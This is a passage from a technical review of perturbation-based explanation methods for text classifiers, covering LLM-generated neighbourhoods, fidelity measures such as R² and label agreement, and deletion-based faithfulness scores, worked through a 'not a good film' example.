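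In the 2023 paper, Cai and colleagues raised an objection to their own approach. The network that writes the sentences is itself a black box, and the quality of the explanations depended heavily on which network they used. They therefore developed XPROB, which edits real sentences by a rule that anyone can check. It takes the 80 counterfactual reviews that have the most similar vocabulary to the input and works the input's words into them one at a time. For each word *w*, it chooses the place in the review that maximises

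*P*(*w* | the word before) · *P*(*w* | the word after) · e^(−*m*)

where *m* is the number of existing words that *w* replaces. The probabilities are word-pair frequencies in a collection of 20,000 reviews, and the last factor discourages large replacements. XPROB edits the edited reviews again until it has about 400 texts, which gradually change from the other class to the input's class.

In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations by masking the words that supported a prediction and inserting words that opposed it. For a BERT classifier of restaurant reviews, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.37 with LIME's explanations, 0.77 with XPROAX's and 0.76 with XPROB's. An explanation took 0.15 seconds with LIME, 8.9 with XPROAX and 1.0 with XPROB. Cai and colleagues acknowledge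 that the test puts LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME has no words from outside the input to insert. XPROB's rule considers only one word on either side, so its sentences are sometimes ungrammatical, such as "desserts were the very bland", which it produced from "the desserts were very bland".

### Rewriting with a large language model

Large language models can write fluent variations of a sentence without special training. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate the neighbourhood, guided by the classifier's outputs so that the samples cover all the classes. As with XPROAX, the new sentences can contain words that the input lacks. LLiMe also returns the edits that change the prediction most. *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (Angiulli and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier version beat well-known competitors on three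 measures, including the effects of removing the highlighted words and of keeping only those words.

Free rewriting makes it harder to separate the effects of individual words. If the language model rewrites "not a good film" as "a dreadful film" and "a wonderful film", both rewrites remove "not" and "good" together. A regression on such samples can estimate the two words' joint effect but not their separate effects. Mihaila and colleagues raised this objection to LLiMe and designed LIME-LLM, published in January 2026, to avoid the problem.

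LIME-LLM returns to LIME's rows of zeros and ones. For each row, the language model writes one sentence, in which it must keep the words marked 1 unchanged and fill the gaps at the words marked 0. Half of the rows get a "neutral" infill, meant to preserve the predicted label, and the other half get a "boundary" infill, meant to push the prediction towards another label. For boundary infills, LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that probably matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms, so that "terrible" does not just become "poor". The kernel averages two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and one on embeddings of whole sentences. Mihaila and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write only 20 sentences per explanation, all in one request. Explaining 150 texts took 58 minutes, compared with 11 hours for LLiMe.

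The design keeps the words separate, but a zero no longer means that the word is gone, as it does in LIME. In LIME-LLM, a zero for "good" might produce "not a great film" in one sample and "not a bad film" in another, so the weight of "good" depends on the mixture of replacements. If the boundary infills mask sentiment words mainly in sentences that the language model has been instructed to flip, the regression will tend to attribute the change to those words, even if other replaced words contributed to it. The explanation could then partly reflect which words the language model treats as important. With only 20 samples, the regression for a 20-word sentence also has more weights to estimate, counting the constant, than data points.

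### What LIME-LLM's scores measure

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers for three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), detecting hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and detecting ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). For each task, they used 50 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen word that people marked as important has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked word. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

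| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting words, and Integrated Gradients uses gradients from inside the network. LIME-LLM scores highest on all three tasks, and Mihaila and colleagues present this result as an improvement in "local explanation fidelity".

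The score compares attributions with the words that people consider good reasons for the label, so it measures *plausibility* rather than faithfulness, which concerns the words that actually drove the classifier. If a classifier recognises hateful posts by a username, a faithful explanation will highlight the username and score badly. Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't remove the problem, because a classifier can reach the right label using words that people wouldn't consider good reasons. According to the paper's appendix, a language model first marked the good reasons in SST-2 and CoLA, and people then checked its marks.

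LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA and 0.336 on HateXplain. An explanation without any signal would score about 0.5, so LIME usually ranked the marked words *below* the unmarked ones. Reversing its rankings would raise the scores to 0.745 and 0.664, higher than LIME-LLM on both datasets. LIME's weights therefore contain a good deal of information about the marked words, but with the opposite sign. Mihaila and colleagues explain the CoLA result by saying that broken samples provide no signal, but that doesn't account for a score so far below 0.5.

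The scores barely changed over 30 seeds, so random sampling is not the cause. The attributions may have been for the wrong class, which reverses every sign when there are two classes. The kernel may also have contributed, since the paper gives LIME's width as 0.75 and calls it the default, but the default for text is 0.25. Deletion alone is an unlikely explanation, because Partition SHAP also deletes words and scored 0.544 on CoLA. Until someone finds the cause, the paper's headline improvement of 135% over LIME on CoLA is weak evidence for the value of fluent text. The margin over Partition SHAP, 0.05 on CoLA and 0.15 on SST-2, is a fairer estimate.

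Some of that margin depends on the choice of language model. On SST-2, LIME-LLM's score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 rather than Claude wrote the sentences. The choice of kernel mattered less. Combining shared words and embeddings scored lower than shared words alone on CoLA (0.598 against 0.622) and lower than embeddings alone on SST-2 (0.681 against 0.697).

### Can infilling make explanations worse?

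*Double Trouble*, by Pham and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that more natural text means better explanations. It examines input marginalisation, a method Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020. The method masks one word, asks BERT for likely replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probability. The word's attribution is the difference in log-odds between the original output and this average.

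However, BERT often predicts the original word. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", it gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average was almost identical to the original output and the attribution was close to zero. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times, and the attribution stayed close to zero each time. The attribution reflected how predictable the word was and hardly depended on the classifier.

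In the running example, simple deletion gives "not" an attribution of −0.8. Suppose instead that a language model fills the gap, restoring "not" 90% of the time and otherwise inserting text that gives the same output as deletion. The average output is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the attribution (on probabilities, for simplicity) shrinks to −0.08.

On three datasets, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deleting one word at a time, and it agreed less well with human annotations on all three. Kim and colleagues, who proposed input marginalisation, had reached the opposite conclusion with a test that replaced words using BERT, as their method does. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words in the test instead, deletion did better, so each test favoured the method that altered text in the same way.

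The results were different when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill all the gaps in LIME's samples with its most likely words. The resulting explanations were slightly but consistently better at finding words whose removal hurt a retrained classifier, but they agreed slightly less with human annotations. So the objection is strongest against replacing single words, where deletion does little damage, and it does not show that infilling is bad for LIME.

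The objection applies only partly to the newer methods. XPROAX, XPROB and LLiMe do not have to fill a gap where the original word is the obvious choice, so a predictable word can be absent from many of their samples. But words that usually occur together, like "hot" and "air", may also disappear together, which again makes their effects hard to separate. LIME-LLM's boundary infills deal with predictable words because the replacement must change the label. Its neutral infills may still make a predictable word look unimportant, because a replacement chosen to preserve the label will often leave the classifier's output almost unchanged.

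Unlike Pham and colleagues, Mihaila and colleagues did not randomise or retrain the classifier. They also did not compare LIME-LLM with LIME plus BERT infilling. Their evidence that infilling helps is agreement with human marks, the one measure on which infilling made LIME slightly worse in *Double Trouble*. It is therefore still unclear whether large language models make LIME's explanations more faithful.

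### Perturbing only part of a long text

In a long document, the problem is the number of words. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a 6,000-word contract that a language model must check for a governing-law clause. A thousand samples are too few to estimate 6,000 weights, and noise hides the few words that matter.

Focus-LIME, published in February 2026, first uses a cheaper proxy model to select which words to explain. It divides the document into paragraphs, runs LIME on the proxy with each paragraph as one feature, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then divides those into sentences and repeats the process until few enough words remain. Finally, it computes the attributions by running LIME on the model that the user wants to explain, keeping each remaining word with probability 0.5 and leaving the rest of the document unchanged.

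Liu and colleagues removed the words each method ranked highest from legal contracts and measured the average fall in the answer's probability over removals of 1 to 100 words. With GPT-4o as the target, the average fall was 0.48 for Focus-LIME and 0 for ordinary LIME. Explaining the proxy alone with 10,000 samples also scored 0. A version of Focus-LIME without the proxy scored 0.49, so the benefit apparently comes from perturbing fewer words, and the proxy mainly makes this cheaper.

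They also narrowed the neighbourhood for film reviews of about 228 words by fixing the least important word at each step. Choosing the best neighbourhood from all the steps improved the same kind of score by 11.4% on average. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the full neighbourhood was one of the options, so the best could not score lower than it.

In the running example, if the proxy gives "not" low importance and Focus-LIME leaves it in place, "good" gets a weight of −0.2, which is exactly its effect in the sentence as written. But "not" gets no weight, even though deleting it would change the prediction.

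## How closely the surrogate matches the model (fidelity)

The neighbourhood determines which altered texts the surrogate should fit, but a simple model may still fit them badly. In the running example, the black box gives "not a good film" a 0.1 probability of being positive, while the equal-weight fit gives it 0.225. *Fidelity* is the agreement between the two models' outputs on a stated set of inputs. It does not depend on whether the black box is right, so if the black box labels an enthusiastic review "negative", a surrogate with high fidelity does the same.

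### Four measures of fidelity

The mean squared error is the weighted average of the squared gap between the two models:

*MSE* = Σ *πᵢ* · (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *g*(*zᵢ*′))² / Σ *πᵢ*

As before, *zᵢ* is a perturbation, *zᵢ*′ is its row of zeros and ones, and *πᵢ* is its weight. Some studies report the square root of the mean squared error (RMSE), which is on the same scale as the probabilities. Either number is hard to judge without knowing how much the black box's output varies over the neighbourhood. An RMSE of 0.05 is good if the output ranges from 0 to 1. If it only ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, a surrogate that always predicts 0.9 does at least as well.

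The coefficient of determination, R², allows for this by comparing the surrogate's error with the variation in the black box's own outputs:

*R*² = 1 − Σ *πᵢ* · (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *g*(*zᵢ*′))² / Σ *πᵢ* · (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *f̄*)²

where *f̄* is the black box's weighted average output. A perfect match scores 1. A surrogate that always answers *f̄* scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Label agreement ignores the size of the gap and counts how often the two models predict the same class:

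*agreement* = (number of perturbations with the same predicted class) / (number of perturbations)

The fourth measure looks only at the input itself. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, presented a set of measures called LEAF, which includes *local concordance*:

*concordance* = max(0, 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *g_K*(*x*)|)

Here *g_K* is the surrogate with only the *K* features that the user sees. This restriction matters for KernelSHAP, which matches the black box exactly at the input only if all its attributions are included. In one of the paper's examples, a random forest predicts a probability of 0.72 that a person is a frequent caffeine consumer. With only the four largest of the ten SHAP attributions, the total is 0.67 and the concordance is about 0.95.

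For the equal-weight fit of "not a good film", the error is 0.125 for all four combinations of "not" and "good", so the MSE is 0.0156. The black box's outputs have a mean of 0.475 and a variance of 0.0919, so R² is 1 − 0.0156/0.0919, or 0.83. The surrogate and the black box give the same label in all four cases. For the full sentence, the error of 0.125 gives a concordance of 0.875. If the user sees only "not", the surrogate's output becomes 0.725 − 0.55 = 0.175 and the concordance rises to 0.925, so leaving out a word can bring the surrogate closer to the black box by accident.

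### From high fidelity to a good explanation

Researchers often use these scores to decide whether to trust the attributions. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which deals with energy systems, treats LIME's coefficients as good representations of the model's local behaviour when the local R² is high. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to document images, treating an explanation with an R² close to 0 as unreliable.

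By this standard, the explanation of "not a good film" is a good one. Yet it gives "good" an attribution of +0.05, although the word lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.2 in this sentence. Inferring that an explanation is good because the surrogate closely matches the model rests on several assumptions that may not hold. The average must cover the inputs the reader cares about, the test must not favour the method it is testing, close probabilities must lead to the same decisions, and two models with similar outputs must produce them for similar reasons.

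### Which inputs the average covers

A surrogate can match the model well on average over a neighbourhood but poorly near the input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, then picked 50 inputs on its decision boundary, where the network's predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger drew 3,000 random points from a bell-shaped distribution around it to fit a logistic surrogate, and another 4,500 to test the surrogate.

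The study compares the surrogate with a stated reference predictor *r*:

*TMS* = 1 − *D*(*g*, *f*) / *D*(*r*, *f*)

*D* is the mean squared error against the black box, and TMS stands for Target-Model Skill. A TMS of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference. Burger's reference always predicts the network's average probability over the fitting points. This makes TMS almost the same as R², which uses the average over the test points instead.

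| Distance from the input | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's overall error was only half its error near the input, because most test points were far away, where the surrogate did well. At the input itself, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. When the network gave 0.5, the surrogate typically gave something like 0.3 or 0.7. These surrogates were trained on the network's labels, but training them on its probabilities instead made almost no difference.

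Burger chose only inputs on a curved boundary, which is the hardest place for a surrogate with a straight boundary to match the model. Inputs well inside a class might show a smaller gap, or none. The experiment still shows that a surrogate can match the model fairly well on average but badly at the input being explained.

With text, the average can include almost no versions close to the original input. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) computed R² for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, using 1,000 random maskings of each. If each word has a 50% chance of being masked, nearly all the test versions of a 300-word review are missing between 120 and 180 words. A high R² then shows that the surrogate predicts the classifier's output when about half the words are masked, but it hardly tests whether the surrogate predicts the effect of changing one word.

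Burger recommends reporting fidelity both near the input and overall, and separately reporting whether the perturbations are valid and how much the attributions change when the sampling changes. Fidelity cannot replace the validity check, because a surrogate could match the black box perfectly on impossible records. In census data, adding random noise to a person's record produced impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses, in about 73% of samples.

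### Scores on a method's own samples

A surrogate is fitted to minimise error over a particular distribution, so testing it on samples from that distribution gives it an advantage over methods that minimise something else. In their toolkit, Amparore and colleagues measure *local fidelity* over LIME's neighbourhood with the F1 score, which is related to label agreement but balances false positives against missed positives. They warn that this could favour methods like LIME, because it captures what LIME optimises.

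In the caffeine example, local fidelity was 0.76 for LIME and 0.38 for SHAP, while local concordance was 0.78 for LIME and 0.95 for SHAP. Each method outscored the other on the measure closer to its own objective. SHAP's low fidelity may also be partly due to how Amparore and colleagues turned its attributions into a linear model. They divided each attribution by the feature's distance from its average, which produces very steep slopes for features close to their average. This problem doesn't arise with text, because a word is either present or absent.

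The running example shows the same advantage without that complication. The table gives the R² on two test distributions for the equal-weight fit, KernelSHAP, and the surrogate from the narrow neighbourhood in which each word stays with probability 0.9.

| Surrogate | Attribution of "good" | R², all combinations equal | R², narrow neighbourhood | Error at the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight fit | +0.05 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
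| KernelSHAP | +0.05 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Narrow fit | −0.15 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.005 |

The equal-weight fit and the narrow fit each score best on the distribution they were fitted to. The narrow fit would get a mediocre score in a test that weights all combinations equally, although it comes closest to what each word does in the sentence as written. A low R² therefore does not prove that an explanation is bad. In the first two rows, the reader sees the same explanation, but its score is 0.83 or 0.66 depending on the constant, which the reader will probably ignore. This may be relevant to a remark by Butler and colleagues that SHAP's R² on masked inputs can be negative. A negative R² shows that the sum of the attributions predicts those outputs badly, but Shapley values do not minimise that prediction error.

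*ABLE* splits the points around an input into a training set and an evaluation set, so a surrogate cannot score well by memorising. But *ABLE* tests each competing method on samples from that method's own neighbourhood, so a method that samples a smaller or smoother region may score higher because that region is easier to fit.

The comparison of XSPELLS with LIME in 2020 had both weaknesses. Lampridis and colleagues reported label agreement for two sets of tweets and two black boxes:

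| Black box and data | LIME | XSPELLS |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, hate speech | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Random forest, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Neural network, hate speech | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Neural network, film reviews | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The XSPELLS tree was tested on the same 200 neighbours it was trained on, and its default settings put no limit on its depth, so it could memorise all of them. LIME's scores came from a different set of texts. The figures therefore don't show which surrogate would match the model more closely on a shared set of new sentences.

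### When probabilities agree and labels do not

A surrogate's probability can be close to the black box's and still give a different class. With a threshold of 0.5, if the black box gives 0.49 and the surrogate 0.51, the error is only 0.02 but the labels differ. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.45 give the same label despite an error of 0.35.

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, found a large gap of this kind in a July study of health data. They used tables of patient features, not text, and explained a random forest on four datasets. Their *score fidelity* is the average of 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| over the test cases, and their *decision fidelity* is the share of test cases in which the surrogate and the forest predict the same class. Both compare the models at the inputs themselves and leave out the neighbours. LIME's results were:

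| Dataset | Score fidelity | Decision fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.890 | 0.932 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.538 |
| Breast cancer | 0.883 | 0.983 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 |

For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the surrogate's label matched the forest's in just over half of cases. Yet the surrogate's probabilities were closer to the forest's here than for early-stage diabetes, where the labels matched in 92% of cases. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the low label agreement to unstable local approximations, but the forest's own uncertainty probably contributed too. The forest classified only 68% of the retinopathy cases correctly, against at least 97% on the other datasets, so many of its probabilities may have been close to one half, where a small error in the surrogate can change the label.

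If so, a score fidelity of 0.832 is also weaker evidence of a close match than it seems. For example, if all the forest's probabilities were between 0.3 and 0.7, a surrogate that predicted 0.5 for every patient would score at least 0.8 without using any patient information. R² and Target-Model Skill would reveal this because they compare the surrogate with a reference predictor, which score fidelity does not do.

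SHAP's score fidelity was 1.000 on every dataset. Qureshi and colleagues used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. Its attributions add up exactly to the model's output, so the researchers rightly don't count the perfect score as evidence that SHAP is better.

A label mismatch is serious because the surrogate then explains a prediction that the black box did not make. In an example from Lampridis and colleagues, a tweet called a film's camera work interesting but its makeup work "surprisingly shoddy". The black box, a random forest, correctly labelled the tweet "negative", while LIME's surrogate labelled it "positive" and gave the word "work" the largest weight. Checking the surrogate's label at the input requires no extra computation, because LIME's software already returns the surrogate's output there.

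### Similar fidelity, different attributions

Even a surrogate that matches the black box's outputs and labels on a sensible set of inputs may have the wrong attributions. Suppose someone changes the weight of "good" in the equal-weight fit from +0.05 to −0.05 and raises the constant to 0.775 to keep the average output the same. R² falls only from 0.83 to 0.80, the labels still agree in all four cases, and the error at the sentence shrinks from 0.125 to 0.075. None of the four measures gives a strong reason to prefer one sign over the other.

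The measures are insensitive here because "not" accounts for most of the variation in the output. A surrogate that uses only "not" reaches an R² of 0.82, and the best possible attribution for "good" adds less than 0.01. The two opposite effects of "good" largely cancel out in the regression, so it adds about as little to R² as a word that has no effect.

Burger found similar behaviour in a random forest that predicts income from six features in census data. For each of 250 people, Burger used LIME's procedure to fit surrogates on several neighbourhoods made from similar real people. In some neighbourhoods, Burger shuffled the values of the features, which preserves each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features. Burger then tested all of a person's surrogates on the same 50 people, the most similar ones in held-out data.

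The mean squared error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but shuffling changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16 to 20% of cases. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8%, so chance explains only some of these changes. With LIME's own way of generating samples, the top feature changed in 90% of cases, and the error rose to 0.017. The measure of fidelity therefore detected the largest change in the explanations but not the smaller ones. Burger points out that none of these explanations is necessarily wrong, since different linear models can describe different aspects of a non-linear one.

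High fidelity is evidence only that the surrogate is a good substitute for the black box on inputs like those in the test. Low fidelity on relevant inputs is more informative, because the attributions then describe a model that behaves differently from the one in use. Testing whether the highlighted words drive the prediction requires changing the text, for example by deleting those words.

### Surrogates that are not linear

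If fidelity is low, a more flexible surrogate can help. In the running example, a linear model leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, and adding one term for "not" and "good" together removes the error. The explanation then has three numbers instead of two. A text of 20 words, however, has 190 possible pair terms, plus terms for larger groups.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made such surrogates practical for long inputs by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. It chooses maskings that let an algorithm from error-correcting codes identify those groups. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it identifies "never" and "fails" as an interacting pair, whereas methods that score single words give each of them a positive attribution. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX improved R² by up to about 20% over single-word methods for long inputs.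 Every method was tested on 10,000 random maskings of each input.

ProxySPEX, the successor to SPEX, reaches the same R² with about a tenth of the queries. It first trains an ensemble of small decision trees to predict the black box's output, then extracts the important groups from the trees. Its R² was 15 to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear surrogate. As Butler and colleagues added samples, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear surrogate had stopped, which is good evidence that the linear surrogate was limited by its form rather than by a shortage of data.

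ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to keep its fidelity, and few readers could follow such a list. Each coefficient belongs to a group of words and is added or subtracted depending on whether the number of masked words in the group is even or odd. Butler and colleagues show how to convert the coefficients into Shapley values and other familiar scores. If the result is one number per word, though, it cannot express the interactions that raised the R².

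Two recent papers on tabular data replace the linear model with more flexible surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) proposed HF-LIME, which fits a spline made of straight pieces joined at bends. Across five datasets and a range of kernel widths, its RMSE was on average 65% lower than LIME's. Much of this improvement came from sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a linear model, had an RMSE 47% lower than LIME's. Using a spline instead of a linear model made HF-LIME's RMSE 32% lower than LEMON's.

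The results behind that average differ widely between black boxes. At LIME's default kernel width on diabetes data, the spline reduced LEMON's RMSE from 0.100 to 0.062 for a random forest, but only from 0.145 to 0.139 for a neural network. For the neural network on breast cancer data, the spline raised the error from 0.228 to 0.287. Shrestha and colleagues assert that the spline is about as interpretable as a linear model, but they did not measure this. They also combine all the pieces that involve a feature into a single attribution, so the attributions do not show the bends.

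The other paper, from March 2026, is Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Their surrogate starts as an ordinary decision tree. They convert it into a small neural network with gradual splits in place of sharp ones, and then train it further on the black box's outputs. With a neural network as the black box, R² was higher than for a linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets:

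| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieves most of the neural tree's gain in fidelity and is much easier to read. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate beats both trees, so more flexibility does not always mean higher fidelity. The neural tree's explanations also vary more between runs than the linear surrogate's on all eight datasets.

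Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that their surrogate stays interpretable because a user can trace an input's path from the root of the tree to a leaf. But with gradual splits, an input goes partly down both branches, so a single path no longer gives the surrogate's exact output. Neither they nor Shrestha and colleagues asked people to read the explanations. Their results justify a flexible surrogate for someone who wants to predict the black box's outputs. For a user who receives only a list of attributions, the fidelity of that list matters, and local concordance is the only one of the four measures that reflects what the user sees.

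### Overfitted models

A finding from August 2026 seems to raise a further problem: fidelity scores stop separating good explanations from bad ones when the black box is overfitted, that is, when it has memorised its training data. The source is Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. Their "fidelity" is not agreement between a surrogate and a black box. They replace the *k* features with the largest attributions by their average values and compute

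*F_k* = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k* features)| / |*f*(*x*)|

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is a deletion test, and the paper interprets it backwards. According to the text, a score near 1 means that removing the features noticeably shifts the prediction. According to the formula, it means that the prediction hardly changes. For a neural network, LIME's top three features scored 0.984, which the paper takes as a sign that they are genuinely important. In fact, removing them changed the output by less than 2% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%.

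The claim about overfitting is based on one classifier, an ensemble of boosted decision trees that predicts malnutrition levels in Madagascar. Its score was 0.62 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed 3 of the 83 features or 82 of them, and it was the same for LIME and SHAP. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence. But if removing three features has the same effect as removing nearly all of them, the model may depend on those three, and both methods may have found them. It is also unclear whether the model was overfitted, since it separated the classes almost perfectly on held-out data. The whole dataset has 253 records, and one of the four classes has only three. The finding therefore gives no reason to distrust R² or label agreement for overfitted models.

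Fidelity measures can also be uninformative when the black box is overconfident. If it outputs 0.99 for every perturbation of a review, a surrogate that gives every word zero weight and always outputs 0.99 has no error and perfect label agreement. R² is undefined because the variance in its denominator is zero. If the outputs vary only slightly, R² depends on differences in the third decimal place that don't affect the decision. An analyst can detect this by reporting the range of the black box's outputs alongside the score, and can then widen the neighbourhood until some perturbations change the prediction.

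## Testing faithfulness by changing the text

Deleting "good" from "not a good film" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.7, so the word supported the prediction. This was not clear from fidelity, because surrogates with opposite signs for "good" fitted almost equally well. Deletion tests like this one try to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the black box's prediction.

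### Faithful, accurate or convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will be misled about how the model reached its prediction.

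Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether it was right would already understand the model. The test should not use the correct labels either, because wrong predictions also need explaining. Better decisions by users are only weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

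Fidelity is closer to faithfulness but does not guarantee it. A surrogate that makes different decisions from the black box cannot be a faithful account of them. But inferring faithfulness from matching predictions assumes that both models reach them in the same way. Suppose that "awful" and "waste" always occur together in real reviews. A classifier that relies on "awful" and another that relies on "waste" can then give every real review the same label for different reasons. Only a text that contains one word without the other can reveal the difference.

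Deletion tests depend on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and report that many researchers rely on it, but they do not endorse it themselves. It is false for "not" and "good", because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it is wrong. They therefore call for graded measures, which might show that a method is faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for another.

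### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

The two most common deletion scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let *f* be the black box's probability for the class it predicted, *x* the full text and *r* the highlighted words. Then

*comprehensiveness* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

*sufficiency gap* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

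Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should weaken when its reasons are removed, and the sufficiency gap should be low, because the reasons should support the prediction on their own. DeYoung and colleagues call the sufficiency gap "sufficiency", although lower values are better. To score a list of attributions, they highlight the words with the highest attributions, as many as people marked on average in that dataset.

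For "not a good film", *f* is the probability of "negative", which starts at 0.9.

| Highlighted | Without them | Comprehensiveness | Only them | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | "a good film": 0.1 | 0.8 | "not": 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "good" | "not a film": 0.7 | 0.2 | "good": 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "not", "good" | "a film": 0.4 | 0.5 | "not good": 0.9 | 0 |
| "not", "a" | "good film": 0.1 | 0.8 | "not a": 0.7 | 0.2 |

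Both scores rank "not" above "good" as a one-word explanation, but their rankings differ for two-word explanations. The sufficiency gap is best for "not" and "good", which reproduce the prediction exactly. Comprehensiveness is higher for "not" and "a" than for this pair, even though "a" has no effect on the classifier. Deleting both "not" and "good" leaves "a film", which is less positive than "a good film", so the more complete explanation gets the lower score. The drops from deleting "not" and "good" separately add up to 1.0, but deleting both causes a drop of only 0.5.

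Deleting one word at a time can miss redundant evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a confident "negative", deleting one barely changes the prediction. That word's comprehensiveness is near zero, although the classifier uses it. A low score for a single word therefore does not prove that the word is irrelevant. Similarly, a small sufficiency gap does not prove that the highlighted words would produce the same prediction alongside other text, since it tests them only on their own.

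### Averaging over several cut-offs

The number of highlighted words is an arbitrary choice, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

*AOPC* = (1/(|*B*| + 1)) · Σ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r_k*) ], for *k* from 0 to |*B*|

where |*B*| is the number of cut-offs and *r_k* contains the words up to the *k*-th cut-off. At *k* = 0 nothing is missing and the drop is zero. The cut-offs are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, and the sufficiency gap has an analogous average.

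A four-word text is too short for these percentages, but cut-offs of one and two words show how the average behaves. The equal-weight fit ranks "not" first and "good" second, which gives an AOPC of (0 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3, or 0.43. LIME's default weights were −0.62 for "not", +0.04 each for "a" and "film", and −0.02 for "good". By absolute size, "a" or "film" ranks second, and the AOPC rises to (0 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.53. LIME's order scores higher because it puts an irrelevant word ahead of a relevant one.

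### Can one explanation win on every score?

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten faithfulness metrics in a common notation. Six use only the order of the features and delete or insert them in that order, as AOPC does. The other four remove many different sets of features and correlate the sum of each set's attribution values with the change in the output.

The correlation scores have an advantage over comprehensiveness, which ignores the size and sign of an attribution once the words are ranked. But they measure nearly the same thing as fidelity. If all the deletions from "not a good film" count equally and the changes keep their signs, the equal-weight fit has a correlation of 0.91, and the square of that, 0.83, is the surrogate's R².

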